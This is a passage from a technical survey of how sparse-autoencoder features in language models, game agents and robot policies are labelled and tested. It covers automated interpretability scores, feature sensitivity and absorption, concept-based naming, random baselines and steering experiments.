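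The researchers looked for features whose activity rose or fell during training. A language model labelled each one, and features with similar labels were then grouped. This produced hypotheses such as "the agent increasingly speaks as Napoleon". For comparison, other language models summarised the games and proposed hypotheses from the summaries alone.

Three people with expertise in Diplomacy and language models rated 54 hypotheses without knowing which method had produced each one. They judged whether they could easily apply each hypothesis to new examples and whether they would want to explore it further. Hypotheses from groups of features scored much better than those from single features on both questions, and hypotheses from summaries also scored well.

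Yan and colleagues then tested whether the hypotheses were useful in practice. A language model had to identify which of two 250-token passages came from earlier in training, once without help and once with a hypothesis as a hint. The hint significantly improved accuracy for 90% of the feature groups, 45% of the single features and 21% of the hypotheses from summaries, even though the experts had liked many of the hypotheses from summaries.

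This version of the test was biased in the features' favor, because one passage in each pair came from examples where the feature had been active. A hint about Napoleon, for example, would often come with a passage in which the agent was playing Napoleon. The percentages for the two weaker groups are also hard to check, because all the examples that the paper lists for them have p-values above 0.05.

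The researchers then gave a similar task to 25 people, who provided 277 answers. Some SAE hypotheses helped, but others, along with most of the hypotheses from summaries, made people less accurate than they were without a hint. Yan and colleagues conclude that even features which seem interesting and helpful "may be worse than useless to humans". People may have done worse than the language models because they saw shorter passages and only three examples per hypothesis. With so few answers, the estimate for any one hypothesis is rough, but the study is still good evidence that a label may not help a person even if an expert approves of it or a language model uses it successfully.

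When the researchers added some of the hypotheses to the untrained model's instructions, its score rose by 14.2%. This suggests that the hypotheses contained good advice about the game, even though people could not use them to date a passage.

### Automated labels and their scores

Testing with people is too slow and expensive for large dictionaries. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel estimate that testing GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units would take more than 200,000 answers and cost about $25,000. An SAE for a language model can have hundreds of thousands of features, so researchers have used language models to read the exemplars instead.

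The best-known early attempt is *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023), by Bills and colleagues, which used GPT-4 to label about 300,000 neurons in GPT-2 XL. As in Cunningham and colleagues' later test of SAE features, the label had to predict the neuron's activation at each token of other excerpts. The *simulation score* is the correlation between the predicted activations $s_t$ and the real ones $a_t$:

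$$\rho = \frac{\sum_t (a_t - \bar{a})(s_t - \bar{s})}{\sqrt{\sum_t (a_t - \bar{a})^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_t (s_t - \bar{s})^2}}$$

Here $\bar{a}$ and $\bar{s}$ are the averages over all tokens. A score of 1 means the predictions rise and fall exactly in step with the neuron's activations, and a score near 0 means the label doesn't help predict them.

Large values dominate the correlation between predicted and real activations. Suppose a feature's activations over ten tokens are 10, 1, 1, 1 and six zeros. A label that predicts activation only on the strongest token scores 0.99, even though it misses the other three firings. The score also ignores scale, so it would be 1 even if every prediction were half the real activation.

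*Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* proposes tests that take less compute and treat a label as a yes-or-no prediction. In *detection*, a language model uses the label to predict which of a few whole excerpts activate the feature. In *fuzzing*, certain tokens in the excerpts are marked, and the model predicts whether they are the ones that activate the feature. Each feature gets 100 excerpts that activate it, ten from each tenth of its activation range, and 100 that don't, so random guessing would be right about half the time.

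For an SAE with about 131,000 features, the median label scored 76% on fuzzing and 74% on detection. Both scores are clearly better than the 51% for random labels, but the scorer was still wrong about a quarter of the time. Detection scores varied widely, with a quarter of the labels at 63% or less and another quarter at 85% or more.

A label can score well on fuzzing but poorly on detection. One feature fires on words such as "is" in "this is technically correct syntax". Its label, which mentions verbs that link a subject to additional information, scored 90% on fuzzing but only 43% on detection. The label describes the marked words well enough, but such verbs are too common for it to help identify the excerpts that activate the feature. Similarly, a label about web addresses with query parameters scored 97% on fuzzing but 0.19 on simulation, because the simulator had to predict which part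 of each address activates the feature.

When people rated how well 81 labels matched their excerpts, the ratings correlated at 0.69 with fuzzing scores, 0.60 with simulation scores and 0.59 with detection scores. These correlations support using the automated scores to sort large numbers of labels, but not to trust any single label. The raters judged the fit while looking at the excerpts, which is much easier than using the label to predict something.

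People were not much better than language models at writing labels. For 100 features, labels written by people scored 75% on fuzzing and 74% on detection, about the same as labels from Llama 3.1 70B and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On simulation, people's labels scored somewhat higher, at 0.36 compared with about 0.3. The scorer was still wrong on about a quarter of the excerpts when it used human labels, so a better labeller may not be enough to prevent these errors. The feature may not have a simple description, or the scorer may be unable to apply a good one.

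### What the labeller sees

The choice of exemplars affects automated labels as much as human ones. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features* compares labels written from only the top examples with labels written from a random sample of firings, or from an equal number of firings in each part of the activation range.

| Examples shown to the labeller | Median fuzzing score | Median detection score |
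|---|---|---|
| Top examples only | 73% | 72% |
| Random sample of firings | 76% | 74% |
| Equal numbers from each part of the range | 77% | 74% |

The average differences are small, but labels based on top examples were more concise and better at rejecting excerpts that don't activate the feature, and worse at recognising weaker firings. Their accuracy also fell faster as the activation decreased. Scoring the labels only on strong activations would not have revealed this weakness.

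Detection scores for an individual feature can differ far more than the medians do. For one feature, the top examples led to a label about buffers that separate or protect things. A labeller that saw examples from the whole range wrote a label that also covered "buff", "buffs" and Buffy, the television character. The broader label raised detection from 74% to 93%. Evidently the feature responded at least partly to the letters "buff", although the top examples made it look like it responded to a concept.

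For another feature, the top examples produced the better label. They were clearly about food, often leftovers, and the resulting label scored 89% on detection. The labeller given a random sample of firings missed this pattern and wrote a vague description of prepositions, articles and possession, which scored 54%. The randomly sampled examples were representative but harder to read. A team could generate one label from each kind of sample and keep whichever predicts new excerpts better.

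The better label also depends on what the team wants to use it for. The tests use equal numbers of excerpts that activate the feature and excerpts that don't, whereas most SAE features activate on less than 0.1% of the data. Suppose a scorer is right on 74% of both kinds, and the feature activates on 100 out of 100,000 excerpts. Using the label, the scorer would flag 74 of those 100, but also about 26,000 of the others, so only about three in every thousand flagged excerpts would activate the feature. A team searching a large collection may therefore prefer a narrow label that rejects more irrelevant text, even if it misses weak activations.

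The excerpts that don't activate the feature can also be too easy to tell apart from those that do. Suppose a feature fires on "bank" only in texts about finance. Random excerpts rarely mention a river bank, so the label "the word bank" would do almost as well as the correct one. To address this, the researchers suggest using excerpts that activate features with similar directions.

### How wrong a high-scoring label can be

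Huang and colleagues tested 300 labels from the top 0.6% of those GPT-4 wrote for neurons in GPT-2 XL, all with simulation scores of at least 0.8. For each label, they had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fit it and put each into a sentence, to see whether the neuron would fire. They also searched a large collection of text for firings and had GPT-3.5 judge whether the activating words fit the label. In a manual check, more than 95% of the resulting sentences were valid.

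GPT-4's labels for neurons had an average F1 score, which combines precision (50%) and recall (64%), of 0.56. Labels assigned to neurons at random scored zero, so GPT-4's labels contained some information, but far too little to rely on. For example, one neuron labelled as responding to reflexive pronouns fired on "themselves" but not on "herself", and it also fired in a sentence about a doorknob.

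Among these 300 labels, the simulation score also didn't predict which were more accurate; its correlation with F1 was −0.1. This may be partly because all the simulation scores were between 0.8 and 1, and a narrow range makes any relation harder to detect. A comparison that included labels with poor scores might well find a positive correlation. But someone who trusted only labels scoring above 0.8 would still have accepted many bad ones.

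Several neurons may together represent a concept, so that a label fits the group better than any single neuron. Huang and colleagues tested this by fitting a simple classifier to the activations of the 16 neurons whose labels were closest in meaning to the label under test. F1 rose to 0.73, but 16 random neurons from the same layer reached 0.69 with the same procedure. Most of the improvement therefore came from fitting a classifier to many neurons, and choosing them by label added little.

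In their causal tests, the researchers swapped a neuron's activation between prompts. For a label about years, they used prompts such as "The year after 2023 is", which the model completes correctly. If the neuron represented the year, replacing its activation with the one from a prompt about a different year should have changed the answer to match that prompt. They found no evidence that the neurons they tested played such a role.

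## Measuring what a feature detects

When a language model uses a label to predict a feature's activations and gets them wrong, the label may be inaccurate or the feature may be unreliable. For example, "grasping a mug" could be a poor description of a feature that fires reliably on something else, or a good description of a feature that misses half the grasps. Researchers can distinguish these cases by testing the feature without writing a label, or by choosing a concept first and counting how often the feature and the concept occur together.

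### New texts that resemble the exemplars

*Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* measures sensitivity without using a label. For each SAE feature, the researchers searched 2 million tokens and collected 15 short excerpts on which it fired: the ten with the strongest activations and five sampled with a preference for strong activations. They had GPT-4.1-mini write ten similar texts and ran them through the original model. The feature's sensitivity is the share of the ten that activate it. The researchers left automated descriptions out of the prompt because, in early trials, adding one made the new texts less likely to activate the feature. The descriptions were apparently too general.

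They applied the test to an SAE with about a million features, fitted to one layer of Gemma 2 2B, a small language model. Most features scored well. But of the 1,347 features with an automated interpretability score of at least 0.9, 82 had a sensitivity of at most 0.5, and 23 of those had a sensitivity of at most 0.2. Each sensitivity score was based on only ten texts. A feature that fires on 70% of such texts in general would score 0.5 or less about 15% of the time, so some of the 82 may have scored that low by chance. It would score 0.2 or less only about once in 600 tries, so chance is a much less likely explanation for the 23. Sensitivity correlated weakly with interpretability (0.24) and hardly at all with how often a feature fires (−0.06), so neither is a substitute for measuring it.

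A low score would mean little if the new texts were bad imitations. To check whether they were, people compared 102 texts with the exemplars of features that had high interpretability scores, without knowing where each text came from.

| Source of the text | Number | Rated indistinguishable from the exemplars |
|---|---|---|
| Real text that activates the feature | 24 | 83% |
| New text that failed to activate the feature | 62 | 79% |
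| New text written for a different feature | 16 | 0% |

Raters called only one of the 62 failed texts unrelated. With so few real texts for comparison, the four-point gap has a margin of error of about 18 points, so the imitations could be somewhat worse than they look. Even so, their flaws are far too small to explain a sensitivity of 0.2.

These figures describe a favourable minority of features. The researchers sampled 10,000 features and kept 2,061. They dropped any feature for which they could not find 15 excerpts, and any that was inactive on more than a tenth of its excerpts after they cut away the surrounding text. The second filter keeps features from scoring badly just because context is missing, but it also removes features that depend on words far back, like Kissane and colleagues' "board" feature.

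Average sensitivity fell as dictionaries grew, from 0.92–0.94 with about 65,000 features to 0.85–0.87 with a million. The researchers found the same trend in smaller SAEs of seven designs, and it remained when they controlled for how often features fire. However, the filters removed 51% of the features at the smaller size and 79% at the larger, so the averages come from differently selected groups.

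Sensitivity differs from recall because it is measured against the exemplars. If the mug feature fires only on grasps of red mugs, its gallery will show red mugs, and new clips modelled on that gallery will too. The feature could then have a sensitivity of 1 while missing most grasps.

### Missed firings and feature absorption

One known cause of missed firings is *feature absorption*, which Chanin and colleagues studied in 2024. According to *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, it occurs when one feature is a special case of another. For example, a feature for mathematics may not fire on text about algebra because a feature for algebra fires instead.

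The sparsity penalty favours this. Suppose a text about algebra produces the activation vector $m + a$, where $m$ and $a$ are the directions for mathematics and algebra, each of length 1 and at right angles to each other. An SAE with one latent for each direction needs two activations of 1, which add 2 to the penalty. A single latent for the combined direction $(m+a)/\sqrt{2}$ reconstructs the same vector with an activation of $\sqrt{2}$, which adds only about 1.41. Training therefore favours an algebra latent that includes the mathematics direction, and the mathematics latent fires only on other branches of the subject. Its top-activating examples are still all about mathematics, so they don't reveal that it misses algebra. A wider dictionary has room for more specialised latents of this kind, which may explain part of the fall in sensitivity.

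If the mug feature misses some grasps, the team should check which other features fire on those steps. Several features together may cover a concept that none of them covers alone, but combining them lowers precision. *Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders* (Tan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) measured both effects in an agent that sorts shapes into four buckets. A hidden rule decides which moves the game accepts, and the agent has to infer it from the results. The researchers know the shape and bucket of every move, so their labels contain no errors.

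For each concept $c$, such as "the agent chose a star", they selected the set $D_c(\tau)$ of features with a precision of at least $\tau$. The group counts as firing if any of its members does:

$$\text{Recall}(c,\tau) = P\left(\text{some } j \in D_c(\tau) \text{ fires} \mid c \text{ is true}\right)$$

At $\tau = 0.8$, the groups had an average recall of 89% and an average precision of 62% over eight concepts, even though each feature in them had a precision of at least 80% for its concept. A group can be less precise than its features when they share their correct firings but not their mistakes. Suppose two features fire on the same 80 grasps, and each also fires on 20 other steps, so each has a precision of 80%. If those 20 steps are different for each feature, at least one of the two fires on 120 steps, of which 80 are grasps, so the pair's precision is 67%.

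The groups for the four buckets had a recall of 100% and a precision of 51%. If the agent uses all buckets equally often, each group must fire on about half of all moves. The high recall is less surprising given that Tan and colleagues trained their SAE to predict the agent's action as well as to reconstruct its activations, and the bucket is part of that action.

### Fixing the concepts first

Ahmed and colleagues measure precision and recall for robot policies with a method they call MIND. Before examining any activations, they list the state and decision concepts a feature could stand for. In simulation, the simulator marks where each concept is true.

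They choose a feature's concept and its firing threshold together. Feature $i$ fires on an activation vector $x$ if its activation $\alpha_i(x)$ is above $\tau\alpha_i^{\max}$, where $\alpha_i^{\max}$ is the highest value it reached while the SAE was training and $\tau$ is 0, 0.1, 0.2 or 0.3. Precision and recall therefore depend on both the concept $c$ and the threshold $\tau$. Ahmed and colleagues allow a pair $(c,\tau)$ only if precision is at least 0.9, recall is at least 0.05 and the feature fires at least 50 times. If several pairs pass, the feature takes its name from the pair that gives the highest recall:

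$$\text{name} = \underset{\text{allowed } (c,\tau)}{\arg\max}\ \text{recall}(c,\tau)$$

The mug feature from the earlier sections, whose highest activation is 9, shows how the threshold works. (The row for 0.2 assumes that 250 of its firings lie between 1.8 and 2.7, and that 150 of these are grasps.)

| $\tau$ | Fires above | Firings | Grasps among them | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
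| 0 | 0 | 2,000 | 900 | 45% | 18% |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 1,200 | 840 | 70% | 17% |
| 0.2 | 1.8 | 850 | 710 | 84% | 14% |
| 0.3 | 2.7 | 600 | 560 | 93% | 11% |

Only the last row reaches 90% precision, so the feature gets the name "grasping, above 2.7", even though it misses 89% of the grasping steps. A MIND name therefore indicates that a feature has high precision but gives very little information about its recall.

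With enough concepts and thresholds to choose from, some features will pass by luck. Ahmed and colleagues therefore retest each name, with its threshold unchanged, on episodes that weren't used to choose it. A name *holds* if it clears the same floors on those episodes, the feature fires in at least five of them, and no single episode accounts for more than half of the firings. The episode requirements keep a name from passing on evidence like twenty clips from two episodes.

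### How many names held

In OpenVLA, the names of 15 to 31 decision features and 13 to 28 state features still held from new starting positions, depending on the set of tasks. Some names also held on a task that was not used in any part of the method. No neuron in the policy, single coordinate of its activations or random direction passed the test. Two dictionaries trained from different random starts shared 81% to 83% of their named features.

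The advantage was smaller in policies with an action expert, a separate network that generates movements. The table counts concepts for which at least one name held. LingBot-VLA, another robot policy, was tested in simulation on 74 concepts per task.

| Policy and task | SAE features | Single coordinates | Random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| LingBot-VLA, lifting a pot | 37–39 | 22–29 | 14 |
| LingBot-VLA, pressing a bell | 16–23 | 12–14 | 12 |
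| π0.5, four simulated tasks | 42–53 | 13–16 | 8–11 |
| π0.5, real robot, stove task | 14 | 0 | 0 |
| π0.5, real robot, cup task | 6 | 0 | 0 |

The SAEs have four times as many features as the layers have coordinates, so they have more chances to match a concept. But when Ahmed and colleagues shuffled the concept labels, no names held on LingBot-VLA or the real robot, so chance alone doesn't explain the names. The features' lead over single coordinates was widest for the robot's state. Many directions in an action expert already follow the coming movement, so single coordinates can detect it nearly as well as features can.

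The last two rows come from the part of π0.5 that processes images and text, and they exclude concepts that are true at every position at once, such as an open hand. In the action expert, 3,231 random directions kept names for such concepts on the stove task, compared with 61 SAE features. The hand command dominates those activations so strongly that almost any direction detects it. A feature named "open hand" with a precision above 90% would have looked like a discovery without the random directions for comparison.

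Ahmed and colleagues then tested whether these features influence the policy's actions. They *clamped* single features, fixing each at 1.5 times its highest recorded activation, while OpenVLA controlled a simulated robot on the unseen task. For 12 of 14 motion concepts, such as "moving up", the share of steps on which the robot moved in the named direction rose from at most 25% to at least 92%. Other features and random directions at comparable strength raised that share by at most eight percentage points. The two exceptions were downward movements, for which the share rose from 34% to 68% and from 35% to 54%. When no feature's name had held up for a concept, the protocol still allowed a feature to stand in for it, so the 14 features may not all have passed the retest.

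In π0.5, clamping features had the opposite effect from the one their names suggested. Clamping the feature named for moving along the positive x-axis cut the share of steps in that direction from 36% to 6%, whereas clamping random features gave 48%. Clamping a feature labelled with the opposite direction, whose label had fallen far below the precision floor, raised the share to 100%, and the robot then failed every attempt. Directions the researchers fitted to the concept labels by ordinary regression also pointed the wrong way, so the SAE doesn't seem to be the cause. In this policy, a feature that reliably predicts a movement may push the arm away from it.

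### Explaining failures with named features

Ahmed and colleagues built MIND to detect when a robot is about to fail and to explain why. For each named feature, their monitor records whether it is on, how much of the time it has been on over three recent windows, and how often it has switched on and off. These numbers form a vector $z_t$, and the failure score $s_t$ is a weighted sum of its entries. The difference from an average successful frame therefore splits exactly into one term per entry:

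$$s_t - \bar{s} = \sum_j w_j\,(z_{t,j} - \bar{z}_j)$$

Adding up the terms for each concept shows which concepts triggered the alarm. In one failed attempt to move a bowl, the largest contributions came from normally always-on features that had turned off, and from the decision to close the gripper. No feature for a grasped bowl had stayed active. A language model summarized this record in a short note.

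On simulated π0.5 tasks, the monitor caught 99% of the failures and gave false alarms on 3% of the successes. A monitor that used the full activations caught 95%, with 6% false alarms, but the two ranked failures above successes almost equally well. On the real robot, neither main monitor was clearly better than chance. The operator stopped failing attempts after about two seconds, which left little failure data to learn from.

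The explanations were much less accurate than the alarms. For OpenVLA, the note gave the right type of failure in only 15 of 48 cases, and a simple mechanical rule applied to the same record did about as well. Ahmed and colleagues attribute this to missing concepts for the stages of the task. Even a feature name that is right 90% of the time can be wrong in the failure it is used to explain. On the real robot, the notes often confused a lid that the hand never grasped with one that it grasped but failed to place, because features for holding the lid fired briefly in attempts without a grasp.

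### Are most robot-policy features memorised?

Ahmed and colleagues present these results as evidence against Swann and colleagues' conclusion that most features are memorised. They object to the averaging of tokens and say that Swann and colleagues never tested a name outside the episodes the labeller had inspected. Swann and colleagues' criteria did include looking at held-out episodes, but a person judged these by eye.

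The counts for OpenVLA are closer than the argument implies. Ahmed and colleagues' highest figures, 31 decision and 28 state features, add up to 59 out of 16,384, or 0.36% of the dictionary. Swann and colleagues classed 0.4% to 0.5% of their OpenVLA features as general, so Ahmed and colleagues found more general features but not a larger share. Ahmed and colleagues' count is also a minimum, because a feature without a name may be general but stand for something that isn't on the list. The count can therefore show that general features exist, but not that most features are general.

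The counts for π0.5 are much larger. The monitor used 4,425 named features, covering just 31 concepts. All had passed the naming rule, but they did not have to pass the retest. Ahmed and colleagues also ran only one task from each suite and tested the names on new layouts of those same tasks. A feature that detects grasps only in one task's scene could keep its name in this test, although Swann and colleagues would call it memorised. The names that held on OpenVLA's unseen task are better evidence of generality.

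The comparison also doesn't show that averaging the tokens caused the low count, because the two teams used different layers, concepts and definitions of a general feature. None of the four ablations in the MIND paper replaces the token-by-token SAE with one fitted to averaged vectors. Applying the naming rule to both kinds of SAE on the same episodes would settle whether averaging matters. The results so far are consistent with these policies having dozens or more grasp and movement features that work across scenes, among thousands of features whose role nobody has established.

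### A game whose rules are known

Board games allow much longer concept lists than robot tasks, because a program can compute any property of a position exactly. In *Interpreting Othello-Playing Transformers via Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Zhang (2026) trained a six-layer network on random games of 6×6 Othello, in which players trap and flip each other's discs. The network receives only the list of moves and predicts legal next moves with 99.6% accuracy. For each layer, Zhang trained an SAE and a *transcoder*, a similar sparse network that reproduces an MLP layer's output from its input.

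Zhang then looked for a rule that predicts when each feature fires. The ingredients were about 700 yes-or-no properties, such as whether an opponent's disc occupies a given square or which discs the last move flipped. A decision tree combined them into a series of up to ten questions. The score is F1, which combines precision $P$ and recall $R$:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

F1 is high only if both are high, and it stays the same whether the feature or the rule counts as the detector.

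| Layer | Transcoder features analysed | F1 above 0.99 | F1 above 0.90 | SAE features with F1 above 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 258 | 58.1% | 85% | 35.8% |
| 2 | 444 | 16.7% | 76% | 28.2% |
| 3 | 647 | 10.4% | 68% | 20.7% |
| 4 | 896 | 4.9% | 49% | 15.4% |
| 5 | 542 | 4.1% | 58% | 10.2% |
| 6 | 2,938 | 1.8% | 71% | 6.8% |

Most first-layer rules are simple. One feature fires until a player takes either of two particular squares. In the game that Zhang examined, it was on for the first six steps. A gallery of its top examples would probably show opening positions, and a viewer would label it "opening". Later layers contain more complicated features, including one for the end of the game, which fires when at least 28 discs are on the board and fewer than three moves are legal. Most of the rules behind the 71% in the last layer are long trees that a person could not easily follow, so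 that figure is less encouraging than it looks.

The 58.1% is 150 of the 258 features that fired often enough to analyse, while 543 transcoder features in that layer fired at all. Zhang also drew balanced samples of positions with the feature on and off, which can inflate F1. Suppose a rule is true on 99% of the positions where the feature fires and on 1% of those where it is silent. In a balanced sample, F1 is 0.99. But if the feature fires on only 1% of positions in real play, then among 100,000 positions the rule is true on 990 where the feature fires and 990 where it is silent. The feature's recall for that rule is then 50%, and F1 drops to about 0.66.

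Zhang tested whether better classifiers would explain more features. Random forests, which combine 100 trees, helped with only 8% to 13% of them. Neither method reached an F1 of 0.9 for another 13% of transcoder features and 20% of SAE features. Zhang concludes that the list of properties is incomplete, especially for features that seem to compute which discs a move would flip. That is plausible, but some of these features may not follow any rule that a person would recognise.

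Zhang also changed features while the network ran. After a move to square 32, Zhang swapped the activations of the features for squares 32 and 18. The probability of a reply that is legal only after a move to 18 rose from 0.05% to 14.1%. This and five other interventions are good evidence about the features involved, but all six took place in a single game.

### Scores from untrained networks and random dictionaries

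A good score is informative only if a method that should fail gets a worse one. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) fitted SAEs to Pythia language models and to copies with random weights. For one kind of copy, they redrew every weight from a normal distribution with the mean and variance of the trained weights. They then had a language model label 100 features per SAE and scored the labels by fuzzing.

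For the largest model, with 6.9 billion parameters, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. In a control, Heap and colleagues gave the trained model a new random vector for every token, even when a word was repeated. Scores then fell to about chance, which shows that the test can detect meaningless features. Random copies of the smallest models also scored lower than the trained versions. Heap and colleagues cite similar results from Bricken and colleagues (2023), who could tell random from trained one-layer transformers by these scores, and Karvonen and colleagues (2024), who found much more structure in trained chess networks than in random ones.

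An untrained network can have interpretable features because it still turns the same word into similar vectors. Heap and colleagues measured how far a feature's activation spreads over different tokens. If $p_k$ is the share of its total activation in the exemplars that falls on token $k$, the entropy is

$$H = -\sum_k p_k \log p_k$$

The entropy of a feature's activation across tokens, measured in bits, is 0 if the feature fires on only one token and 3 if its activation is divided equally among eight. Entropy increased in later layers of trained models but stayed low in random models, so the random models' features mostly responded to one or a few tokens. A label such as "the word *bridge*" can be perfectly accurate for such a feature. A high score for that label shows that someone can predict when the feature fires, but not that training created the feature or that the model uses it.

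MIND's naming rule passes this check, at least on OpenVLA. In an SAE fitted to an untrained copy, 84% of the features never fired, and none of the others had a name that held up. The concepts on Ahmed and colleagues' list are harder to read off the input than a word's identity, but a classifier trained on activations from the image-and-text part of an untrained π0.5 still recognised the concepts of the stove task fairly well, with a median AUROC of 0.87. (AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen positive case scores above a randomly chosen negative one, so guessing gives 0.5.) The untrained network still receives the camera image and the joint positions.

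Researchers can also randomize parts of the SAE. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) compared ordinary SAEs for language models with versions that had encoder or decoder directions fixed at random values. In another version, the decoder directions could change but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points.

| Measure | SAEs with random parts | Fully trained SAEs |
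|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction (explained variance) | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Sparse probing, or how well single features match known concepts | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Causal editing, or how precisely features can change one fact | 0.73 | 0.72 |

These versions are only partly random. When the decoder is fixed, the encoder can still learn when each feature should fire. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can also have a similarity of 0.6 to something it learned, while unrelated directions in a space of more than 2,000 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. Trained SAEs may still learn something, but the result shows that an interpretability score of 0.90 is weak evidence that an SAE has found the directions the model uses.

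Korznikov and colleagues also made artificial data from 3,200 known directions, with about 20 present in each vector. When some directions were much more common than others, four types of SAE all reached an explained variance of about 0.71. Three of the four recovered only 7% to 9% of the true directions, nearly all of them common ones, and the best recovered 43%. Zhang argues that any features without a clear rule must reflect the Othello network itself, because the network's accuracy barely changes when an SAE or transcoder replaces part of it. These results weaken that argument, because they show that an SAE can preserve most of the information in a set of vectors and still divide it into the wrong directions.

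Descriptions assigned to the wrong features also provide a useful baseline. In Rogers, Lin and Brown's *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?* (2026), descriptions of robot-policy features predicted activations on new clips with an average AUROC of 0.76, but descriptions shuffled between features still reached 0.58.

### Missing concepts, wrong labels and artificial inputs

A fixed list of concepts can leave a feature unnamed or give it the wrong name. If the mug feature responds to the gripper hiding part of the mug, and "mug partly hidden" isn't on the list, "grasping" may be the only concept that meets the precision floor. Retesting on new episodes won't expose the mistake if every grasp in them also hides part of the mug. The team can guard against this by adding rival explanations to the list and including matched non-events that distinguish between them.

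Mistakes in the annotations matter most for rare concepts. Suppose 5,000 of 100,000 steps show grasping, and a perfect feature fires on all of them and only them. An annotator marks every real grasp but also mistakenly marks 2% of the other 95,000 steps. That adds 1,900 false grasps, and the feature's measured recall falls from 100% to 72%. On the real robot, Ahmed and colleagues left a label blank whenever a measurement error could have changed it, and they found no mistakes in 30 demonstrations. Leaving uncertain labels blank makes the remaining ones more reliable, but it also removes borderline moments, when a feature is probably most likely to be wrong.

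Generated inputs have the opposite weakness, since a language model tends to write typical examples. In the sensitivity study, 28% of pairs of new texts for the same feature shared a run of at least two tokens leading up to the place where the feature should fire, compared with 18% of pairs of real exemplars. A feature that detects common phrasings but misses unusual ones could therefore score too high. For the mug robot, the equivalent would be to stage new grasps in a simulator. The team should vary the mugs, lighting and camera angle at least as much as its recordings do, because otherwise the feature could score well by recognising twenty versions of the same scene.

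## Testing what a feature does to behaviour

A feature can detect a concept reliably and still have no effect on the network's output, or have an effect that its label doesn't suggest. In π0.5, clamping a feature named for a movement made the arm perform that movement less often. To learn what a feature does, a team has to change the feature's activation while the network runs and compare the result with a normal run.

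### Firing on a word and promoting a word

In most SAEs, the encoder uses one set of weights to detect a feature and the decoder uses another to add it back. Only the encoder and the layers before it affect which examples activate the feature most. Raising feature $i$ by an amount $s$ adds $s\,d_i$ to the activation vector, where $d_i$ is the feature's direction in the decoder, and the later layers determine how this changes the model's behaviour.

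Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, measure the two roles separately in Gemma 2 language models. They pass $d_i$ directly to the model's output stage, a technique called the *logit lens*, and list the 20 tokens it favours most. A feature's *input score* is the share of its top-activating tokens that appear on this list. For the *output score*, they give the model the neutral prompt "In my experience," and turn the feature far up. They then find the listed token that now ranks highest among the model's predictions and compute

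$$P = \left(1 - \frac{r}{|V|}\right)p$$

where $r$ is the token's rank, $|V|$ is the size of the vocabulary and $p$ is the token's probability. The output score is the increase in $P$ over the normal run.

One feature from layer 8 fires on the word "primary" and has an input score of 0.82 but an output score of almost zero. At high strength, it made the model repeat "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". A feature from layer 22 has an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81, and its listed tokens are all forms of "hair". At a suitable strength, the model continued "She saw" with a fluent sentence about a girl whose hair was a mess. At a higher strength, the model only repeated "hair".

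The "primary" feature has an effect, since the model continued as though that word had appeared in its input. The output score misses this because it measures only the effect on the listed tokens. A low score therefore means that a feature doesn't promote its listed tokens, but the feature may still affect the output in other ways.

Arad and colleagues scored 100 random features from every layer, 6,800 in all. In the first half of each model, features tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero. The pattern reversed in the last third, and both scores were low in the layers between. The very few features that scored high on both often promoted words that commonly appear with their main word, as when a "contact" feature made the model write "lenses".

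A feature with an input score of zero can still have consistent exemplars. One example could be a feature that fires on "her" in "she brushed her" and promotes "hair". Someone who labelled it from the highlighted words would name "her" rather than the feature's effect, and might be surprised by the result of steering it.

Choosing features by output score improves steering. Steered texts of up to 20 tokens contained an average of 0.5 to 0.6 listed tokens across all the sampled features, and 1.1 to 1.4 across those with output scores above 0.9. Random subsets of the same size showed no significant improvement. This test favours the output score, because both measures count the same listed tokens. AxBench, a benchmark by Wu and colleagues, is more independent. It grades steered text on whether it contains a given concept, reads fluently and follows the instruction.

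| Features used for steering | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE features, as Wu and colleagues reported | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE features, Arad and colleagues' own run | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| The same, keeping output scores of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |

Arad and colleagues report a two- to threefold improvement over the published scores. Compared with their own unfiltered run, the score rose by a factor of 1.9 at layer 20 and 1.2 at layer 31. The filtered averages also leave out every concept whose feature failed the filter. The filter helps, but by less than they report, and asking for the concept in the prompt scored above 1.07 at both layers.

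*Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) also found that using only the features whose activations correlated most strongly with a behaviour was not the best choice across several steering methods and tasks. Features that pointed in a similar direction to a probe (a classifier fitted to the model's activations) tended to work about equally well.

### The same feature in different contexts

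Steering also assumes that a feature does much the same thing each time. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, tested this on one layer of Gemma 2 2B with three types of SAE. They removed a feature $j$ in many contexts and recorded how the model's scores for every possible next token changed:

$$\Delta_j^{(c)} = \phi^{(c)}(\hat{h}_j) - \phi^{(c)}(\bar{h})$$

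Here $\bar{h}$ is the SAE's reconstruction of the activation vector in context $c$, $\hat{h}_j$ is the same reconstruction without feature $j$, and $\phi^{(c)}$ is the rest of the network. Both runs start from a reconstruction, so the SAE's own errors can't be mistaken for an effect of the feature.

To see whether the changes agree, they scaled each one to length 1, giving vectors $v_1, \dots, v_n$, and averaged the cosine similarity over all pairs:

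$$C = \frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i \neq k} \langle v_i, v_k \rangle$$

A value near 1 means removing the feature always shifts predictions in the same direction. Further tests check for looser patterns, such as changes that stay within a few dimensions.

They expected the answer to depend on the feature's job. *Value-like* features carry stable information, such as the country a city is in. *Pointer-like* features support an operation whose result depends on the prompt, such as finding an earlier occurrence of a phrase and copying the word after it. Copying "apple" and copying "car" require the model to favour different tokens, so a feature that helps with copying can't have one fixed effect on the output.

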